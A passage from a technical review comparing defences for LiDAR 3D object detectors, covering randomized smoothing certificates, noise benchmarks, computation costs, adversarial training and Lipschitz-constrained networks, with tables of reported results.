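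SECOND's certified boxes are also in doubt because two appendix tables contradict each other. One shows a certified IoU of 0.5 for rotations of up to 10 degrees in all 62 scenes. The other covers 15 of the same scenes, apparently with the same noise, and shows none certified, even at an IoU of 0.3.

The distance results contain a smaller discrepancy. For the ordinary CLOCs at 10 to 12 m, Det@80 is 100% in the main table and 93.5% in the appendix.

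For turns, the confidence results for CLOCs and FocalsConv are consistent. The main table and the appendix agree, no certified score exceeds the score under attack, and no score rises as the range of turns widens. The last two points also hold for SECOND's Det@50 figures. These results support the conclusions that, for a nearby simulated car, smoothing can prevent a collapse in confidence at large angles and the best noise level depends on the detector. They do not establish how much smoothing reduces clean accuracy.

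### Ordinary detectors on noisy scans

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues measured how noise affects detectors that had not been trained for it. They applied 27 kinds of disturbance, including snow, missing points and Gaussian noise, to three driving datasets to create the benchmarks KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. The Gaussian noise moves every point and comes in five strengths, with standard deviations from 2 to 10 cm.

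The table gives the AP for cars at KITTI's middle difficulty level, averaged over the five strengths.

| Detector | Clean AP | AP with Gaussian noise | Share of AP lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 78.4 | 74.7 | 5 |
| SECOND | 81.6 | 64.9 | 20 |
| PV-RCNN | 84.4 | 65.1 | 23 |
| PointRCNN | 80.6 | 61.2 | 24 |
| 3DSSD | 80.0 | 59.1 | 26 |
| EPNet (with camera) | 82.7 | 60.9 | 26 |
| Focals Conv (with camera) | 85.9 | 82.1 | 4 |

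Most detectors lose a fifth to a quarter of their AP, but PointPillars and Focals Conv lose hardly any. PointPillars may lose little because it groups points into columns that aren't divided by height, so noise in a point's height can't move the point into another column. Focals Conv uses a camera, but that alone doesn't explain its result, because EPNet also uses one and loses the most.

Small objects suffer more. SECOND's AP falls from 51.1 to 24.8 for pedestrians and from 66.7 to 48.0 for cyclists. *COMMIT* tested neither class.

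Noise on an object's surroundings also lowers detection accuracy. When Dong and colleagues added noise only to the points inside the objects' boxes, SECOND lost 9.3 points of AP for cars, compared with 16.7 when they added it to the whole scan, as smoothing always does.

On nuScenes-C, Gaussian noise lowers mAP from 59.3 to 45.8 for CenterPoint and from 68.5 to 60.6 for BEVFusion, which uses cameras as well as LiDAR. PointPillars falls from 27.7 to 19.4, the largest relative loss among the six detectors that use LiDAR, although it was among the most stable on KITTI-C. Noise tolerance evidently depends on the dataset and training as well as the detector's design.

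Averages over the five strengths hide how suddenly accuracy drops. *RoboFusion* (2024) reports each strength separately for LoGoNet and RoboFusion-L, two detectors that combine camera and LiDAR. RoboFusion-L also uses features from a general-purpose image model. The last column of the table is calculated from the certified-radius formula. It gives the largest ℓ2 radius that smoothing at the same noise level could certify for a yes-or-no result, such as "the car is found", if all 1,000 noisy copies agreed.

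| Noise level | LoGoNet, AP | RoboFusion-L, AP | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 88.0 | – |
| 2 cm | 84.7 | 85.4 | 4.9 cm |
| 4 cm | 82.5 | 84.7 | 9.8 cm |
| 6 cm | 77.4 | 81.4 | 14.8 cm |
| 8 cm | 47.3 | 73.6 | 19.7 cm |
| 10 cm | 17.3 | 57.8 | 24.6 cm |

With noise of up to 4 cm, both detectors lose less than 4 points of accuracy. LoGoNet loses 30 points between 6 and 8 cm and another 30 between 8 and 10 cm. A noise level of 4 cm would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, but its certificate would cover very little, since a radius of 9.8 cm allows 100 points in the point cloud to move by about 1 cm each.

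The noise levels in *COMMIT* are probably 25 and 50 cm, which are 2.5 and 5 times the strongest noise in these benchmarks. LoGoNet would probably detect almost nothing in such scans. The smoothed SECOND still placed its boxes well at 25 cm, presumably because it had trained on that noise and the car was close. The benchmark figures therefore can't predict a smoothed detector's clean AP. They come from single noisy scans, without the retraining or the median that would recover some of the loss.

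Few studies have tested how much accuracy retraining recovers. Dong and colleagues tried several ways of varying the training data, such as dropping points or mixing parts of different scans, and found little benefit. None of these was the noise-augmented training that smoothing relies on. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) had more success adapting detectors, raising AP under a mix of six disturbances in 11 of 12 combinations of detector, object class and dataset. It also reports clean AP alongside AP on disturbed scans, a comparison that *COMMIT* lacks.

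Recent designs try to remove noise inside the detector. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, say that detectors combining camera and LiDAR data are still vulnerable to noise. They train an image network to reconstruct clean images from noisy, partly masked ones, and use it to guide the part of the detector that processes points. This network resembles the denoisers used in smoothing, but smoothing a LiDAR detector would need a denoiser for point clouds.

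### Random noise and chosen displacements

Detectors tolerate random shifts far better than shifts chosen by an attacker. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, an attack that moved points by up to 10 cm left PointPillars with 10.6% of its clean mAP on KITTI and 3.5% on CARLA. Random noise on KITTI-C left PointPillars with 95% of its AP for cars. The two tests differ in classes and in how they limit the movement, but that can hardly explain so wide a gap. Smoothing exploits this gap by replacing one input that the attacker controls with many copies dominated by random noise.

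An unsmoothed detector that does well on random noise may still be easy to attack. On KITTI-C, random noise reduces the accuracy of PointPillars less than that of SECOND, but the attack in *LiDAR-SHIELD* reduces it more. The score on random noise is more relevant for choosing a base detector to smooth, because smoothing gives the detector randomly perturbed inputs. More detailed scans don't reliably protect a detector from attacks. Chandorkar and colleagues found that attacks which shift points still worked on Waymo, whose scanner has 64 laser beams, twice as many as the one in nuScenes.

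### Strict thresholds magnify the loss

Noise can shift a box slightly without hiding the object, and the overlap threshold decides whether such a shift matters. Take a car box 1.6 m wide that is correct except for a sideways error of 0.3 m. The boxes share 1.3 m of width and together cover 1.9 m, so

IoU = (1.6 − 0.3) / (1.6 + 0.3) ≈ 0.68

The detection falls below KITTI's threshold of 0.7 for cars but is well above the 0.5 used in *COMMIT*. A detection can be off sideways by up to 28 cm at the 0.7 threshold and 53 cm at 0.5.

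The table shows what share of the final boxes would pass if their sideways errors were normally distributed around zero and everything else about them were correct.

| Standard deviation of the error | IoU of at least 0.5 (%) | IoU of at least 0.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 100 | 99.5 |
| 20 cm | 99.2 | 84.2 |
| 30 cm | 92.5 | 65.3 |

When the typical error grows from 10 to 20 cm, the detector loses less than 1 point at the lower threshold and about 15 at the higher one. Taking the median over many noisy copies removes most of the scatter between them, but not an error they share, such as a tendency to place cars too far to one side.

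SECOND's results in *COMMIT* follow this pattern. For turns of up to 10 degrees, doubling the noise left its AP@50 under attack at 100% but reduced its AP@80 from 100% to zero.

The allowable error is even smaller for pedestrians. A sideways error of 20 cm lowers the IoU of a box 0.6 m wide to 0.5, KITTI's threshold for that class.

Certificates are even harder to obtain at strict IoU thresholds, because the bound on the IoU is loose. In the turning test at σ = 0.25, every detector's certified score falls to zero at an IoU threshold of about 0.6, so none has a certified box at KITTI's higher threshold for cars.

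## What does smoothing cost to run, and how do other defences compare?

A smoothed detector runs once for each noisy copy of a scan, rather than once per scan. With 1,000 copies per scan and a LiDAR that delivers 10 scans a second, the detector has to run 10,000 times a second. Lang and colleagues reported in 2018 that PointPillars, a detector built for speed, handles 62 scans a second on one graphics card. At that rate, keeping up with the LiDAR would take about 160 cards.

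Certifying a scene takes far more computation. For turns of up to 30 degrees, *COMMIT* checks 600 steps with 1,000 copies each, which requires 600,000 detector runs per scene. At 62 runs a second, that takes 2.7 hours for one scene and about a week for all 62 test scenes. This is manageable because certification happens once, before the detector goes into use, and many machines can share the work.

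Newer chips are faster, but SECOND probably takes longer to run on a noisy scan than on a clean one. It saves time by skipping empty voxels, and noise of 25 cm spreads the points of a flat surface over many more voxels. Computers that fit in a vehicle are also slower than those in a data centre. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, certifying a small image with 100,000 copies took 9.8 seconds on a data-centre processor and 91.8 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a compact board for robots.

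### How many copies does a prediction need?

Huang and colleagues describe prediction with their smoothed detector as efficient, which is true relative to certification because prediction needs one set of copies instead of 600 sets. But processing the 1,000 copies in that set still takes 1,000 times the work of running an ordinary detector once.

A vehicle could use fewer copies, but this would make its estimate of the median rougher. The certificates apply to the exact median, which the vehicle can only estimate. In the earlier example, the estimates of a car's centre have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and an attack can move the exact median by at most 5 cm. For this case, the last column of the table gives the limit that the estimated median stays within, with 99.9% probability in either direction.

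| Copies per scan | Runs per second | Typical error without attack | Limit under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 210 | 2.7 cm | 13.4 cm |
| 101 | 1,010 | 1.2 cm | 8.9 cm |
| 1,001 | 10,010 | 0.4 cm | 6.2 cm |

With 21 copies, three or four of the 2018 graphics cards would be enough. So the claim of efficiency is plausible for a few dozen copies, but not for the 1,000 that certification uses.

### Certifying with fewer runs

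The simplest saving is to draw fewer copies and accept a smaller certified radius. Seferis and colleagues estimate that n copies give, on average, this share of the radius that unlimited sampling would give:

share ≈ 1 − 1.64z/√n

where z is 3.29 for an error rate of 0.001. The share is 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The estimate assumes that most inputs have a clear majority label, with pA above about 0.7.

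They tested it on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, by certifying whether its answers were harmful. The radius from 100 copies was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and half the radius from 10,000. On four data-centre processors, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. Running up to about 50 copies took hardly longer than running one, because the processors could handle them in parallel.

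For a detector, fewer copies widen the bounds on the box. In the example above, *COMMIT* can certify with 1,000 copies per step that the median moves by at most 6.6 cm. With 100 copies, the limit would be about 10.5 cm, but a scene would take 60,000 runs instead of 600,000.

Stopping early saves runs. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) fix the required radius in advance and sample in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 noisy copies. After each stage, they stop if the votes are enough to prove the radius or if a proof looks very unlikely. They divide the permitted error among the stages so that stopping early doesn't weaken the guarantee.

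On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, the first 100 copies were enough to settle 75% of the images for a classifier trained on noise, and the average number of copies fell by a factor of 20. At a radius of 0.75, it fell by a factor of only 6, because larger radii require larger majorities. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that Voráček's confidence sequences, which allow a check after every copy, cut certification time from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy.

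Early stopping would suit *COMMIT*'s detection certificate, which tests a yes-or-no condition at each step. If an attack within the step can be up to half as large as the noise, at least 69% of the copies must give a confidence of 0.8 or more. When every copy tested does, 26 copies are enough to prove that the 69% threshold is met, at the error rate for 600 steps. A scene where this happens at every step would need 15,600 runs instead of 600,000. The certificate for the box would gain less because it requires locating percentiles.

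### Ensembles

Horváth and colleagues also improve the base classifier, by averaging the class scores of several networks that differ only in their random starting values. Noise pushes each network's scores around a little differently, so part of the disturbance cancels out. If ζ is the correlation between the disturbances in two networks, averaging k of them multiplies the variance by

(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

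With ζ = 0.5, ten networks reduce the variance to 55% of a single network's, and no number of networks can reduce it below 50%. When the variance is smaller, more of the noisy copies get the majority label.

Using an ensemble of networks can be a better use of computing time than drawing more noisy copies. For one CIFAR-10 image, Horváth and colleagues calculated that going from one network to 50 would raise the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times more copies would raise it by only 28%. Noisy copies of that image often received different labels. An ensemble helps little when nearly all the copies already receive the same label.

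Ensembles can also recover some clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, an ensemble of ten networks trained with noise augmentation raised clean accuracy from 65.8% to 69.0%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 22.0% to 29.8%. On ImageNet with σ = 1.0, an ensemble of three raised clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Ten networks take ten times as long as one to process each noisy copy, but stopping when the first two agreed made the ensemble 3.25 times faster and kept 81% of the gain in average certified radius.

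A detector such as SECOND gives scores and corrections for the same 70,000 anchors every time, so an ensemble of networks could average these before non-maximum suppression. Nobody appears to have tried this or early stopping in a smoothed 3D detector.

### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the 2026 method that calculates the effect of noise from one network run, cut certification time to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer, it took 1.4 seconds instead of 690.9.

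However, the paper's results show that Laplace-Bridged Smoothing does not certify the smoothed classifier it is meant to approximate. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a network trained without noise reached 8.4% accuracy under ordinary smoothing, but the paper reports 85.4% for the same kind of network under Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. A good approximation would have given a similar figure to ordinary smoothing, so the usual proof does not support these certificates. The method would suit LiDAR even less, because it assumes that the network's features change almost linearly with the input, and they change abruptly when points cross voxel borders.

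*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* acknowledges that its method gives up part of the guarantee. The method first runs a compute-intensive certification procedure on a few hundred unlabelled inputs. It then sets a threshold for the classifier's confidence on a single noisy copy of an input, so that few of the inputs that didn't receive a certificate pass. New inputs only have to pass this threshold.

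The guarantee is an average over future inputs. At most 5% of them may receive approval although an attack has changed their label. An attack can also make approval more likely, so on clean inputs the threshold has to keep the rate of possible false approvals below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

With σ = 0.5, this rate is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 but 0.08% at 0.75. A few hundred inputs cannot confirm a rate as low as 0.08%, which is why the standard version certifies nothing at a radius of 0.75 on ImageNet. The next table shows the results at a radius of 0.14. "Fallback" means running the ordinary certificate on every input that the threshold rejects.

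| Method on ImageNet | Runs per image | Images certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1 |
| Threshold only | 51 | 56.1 |
| Threshold with fallback | 829 | 72.4 |

Of the 51 runs, 50 are for choosing the label. The fallback certifies slightly more images than ordinary smoothing because some of its approvals are false.

An error rate of 5% may be acceptable for checking a large dataset, one of the uses the paper suggests. For a car that scans 10 times a second, it would allow one false approval every two seconds on average. The errors could also concentrate on rare objects, since the guarantee does not hold for each class separately. Like Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method has been tested only on classifiers.

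### Smoothing without a certificate

A system that doesn't need a proof of robustness can use smoothing with very few noisy copies of its input. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) averages predictions over 20 noisy versions of a vehicle's past path. The attacker drives up to 1 m off the original path so that another car mispredicts where the attacker will go.

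They tested two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on simulated left turns and on recordings from German roundabouts. They added noise either to the vehicle's positions or to its control inputs, such as acceleration. The table gives the average prediction error in metres for the setting that worked most consistently with each predictor. This was position noise for Trajectron++ and control noise for ADAPT, both at a level of 0.25 m and without retraining.

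| Predictor and scene | Clean, ordinary | Clean, smoothed | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 | 1.16 | 2.95 | 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 0.34 | 6.34 | 2.71 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack in all four cases, though barely in the first. Three of the cases fit Schumann and colleagues' conclusion that smoothing reduces clean accuracy marginally at most. But for Trajectron++ at roundabouts, the clean error nearly tripled, and even the best setting with retraining only brought it down to 0.30 m. This predictor was the most accurate before smoothing, so it had the most accuracy to lose. The effect on clean error also depends on the type of noise. Position noise of 0.25 m raised ADAPT's clean error at roundabouts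 from 0.54 to 1.50 m.

Schumann and colleagues do not say whether the attacks took the smoothing into account. Without a certificate, a defence must be tested against attacks that do. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan moved points by up to 10 cm, PointPillars kept 7.3% of its clean mAP on KITTI. Adding 1 cm Gaussian noise to the attacked scan raised this to 14.1% when the attacker ignored the noise, but it fell to 6.8% when the attacker chose the attack by averaging over many noisy copies. Their defence is much weaker than smoothing because it used one copy and little noise, but the same kind of attack could target a smoothed model.

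### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, and the finished detector needs only one run per scan. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that adversarial training makes LiDAR detectors more robust but lowers their clean accuracy, and they designed balanced adversarial focal training to reduce that drop.

Their method trains on each scan twice, once clean and once with an attack that moves points by up to 5 cm. Adding the two errors directly could let one dominate, so the method gives more weight to whichever version the detector currently finds harder. It first converts the two errors, L_clean and L_adv, into shares that add up to 1:

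p_clean = exp(−L_clean) / (exp(−L_clean) + exp(−L_adv))

p_adv = 1 − p_clean

Each version then gets a weight proportional to

−(1 − p)² ln(p) + 0.5

If the clean error is 1 and the attacked error is 2, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the weights are 30% for the clean scan and 70% for the attacked one. The constant 0.5 keeps the easier version from dropping out of training. Zhang, Hou and Yuan report that their method balances accuracy and robustness better than conventional adversarial training.

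The attack used in training takes a single step, which keeps the extra computation moderate. But the detector learns to resist only the kind of attack used in training, and there is no proof that it resists stronger attacks or attacks that add points instead of moving them.

### Lipschitz-constrained detectors

Lébé and colleagues limit how strongly the network can react to any small change in its input, whatever the attack. Their detector, LipSSD, adapts SSD, a fast detector for photographs. Nearly all its layers up to the class scores can pass a change on but not enlarge it. A second version, SLipSSD, relaxes the limit to gain accuracy.

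The limit does not produce a certificate, partly because Lébé and colleagues left the layers that calculate the box coordinates unconstrained. They did so because it is unclear how accurately constrained networks can predict such numbers. Non-maximum suppression and matching boxes by IoU are also obstacles to a proof.

On KITTI's photographs, an attack on the box positions with an ℓ2 norm of 1 reduced mAP from a clean value of 79.8 to 27.5 for the ordinary SSD, from 80.0 to 63.8 for SLipSSD and from 76.8 to 70.4 for LipSSD. If spread evenly over the image, such an attack would change each colour value by only about a seventh of one brightness step, so the ordinary SSD was very fragile.

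Clean accuracy fell much more on Pascal VOC, a photo dataset with 20 object classes instead of three. The table includes SSD with adversarial training, which Lébé and colleagues also tested on Pascal VOC, and Chiang and colleagues' smoothed YOLOv3. All scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Defence | Photographs | Clean AP, undefended | Clean AP, defended | Guarantee | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
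| Median smoothing with denoiser | MS-COCO | 48.7 | 32.0 | Up to a certified radius | 2,000 |
| Adversarial training | Pascal VOC | 78.7 | 64.1 | None | 1 |
| SLipSSD | Pascal VOC | 78.7 | 65.1 | None | 1 |
| LipSSD | Pascal VOC | 78.7 | 56.6 | None | 1 |
| SLipSSD | KITTI | 79.8 | 80.0 | None | 1 |
| LipSSD | KITTI | 79.8 | 76.8 | None | 1 |

Smoothing had the largest relative loss, about a third, but the detectors and datasets differ, and its denoiser was an early one. The results on KITTI suggest that robustness may reduce accuracy only slightly when there are few classes, as in driving, but those results are for boxes in photographs. In a LiDAR detector that uses voxels, a tiny movement can carry a point across a voxel border, causing a jump that limiting the later layers does not remove. Smoothing avoids this problem because its proof does not depend on how the detector works inside.

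LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD but is no slower to run. It also combines well with adversarial training. On Pascal VOC, adversarially trained SLipSSD had a clean mAP of 61.2, slightly below the 64.1 of adversarially trained SSD, but it did better on all four attacks that were not used to train either model.

### Does a certificate make a detector secure?

Smoothing is the only defence in this comparison that comes with a proof, so the extra computation is hard to justify if the proof adds no security. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, partly because a system can certify an input that someone has already attacked. They also object that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect too much. Horváth and colleagues had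 a similar worry about their own work: someone might persuade regulators that such methods protect against real threats in general, although the results do not yet extend to realistic attacks.

The best reply to the first objection is that a large enough certificate around the received input also covers the original, if the attacker's limit is known. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives the general rule that the certificate has to cover the reverse of the attacker's change. The reverse of moving points is a movement of the same size, while an attacker who can add points makes it necessary to certify the received scan against deletion.

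This reply depends on a limit that the detector cannot enforce. The guarantee from Gaussian smoothing holds only up to a maximum total displacement, and an attacker who injects points with a laser is not bound by that maximum. Other parts of the vehicle would have to detect or prevent such attacks.

*COMMIT*'s certificates avoid the first objection because they apply to test scenes that nobody has tampered with, but the other two objections still apply. FocalsConv's certified detection rate is 100% for turns of up to 30 degrees, but that figure doesn't cover laser attacks or other vehicles in the scene. A buyer who sees only the percentage could easily miss these limits.
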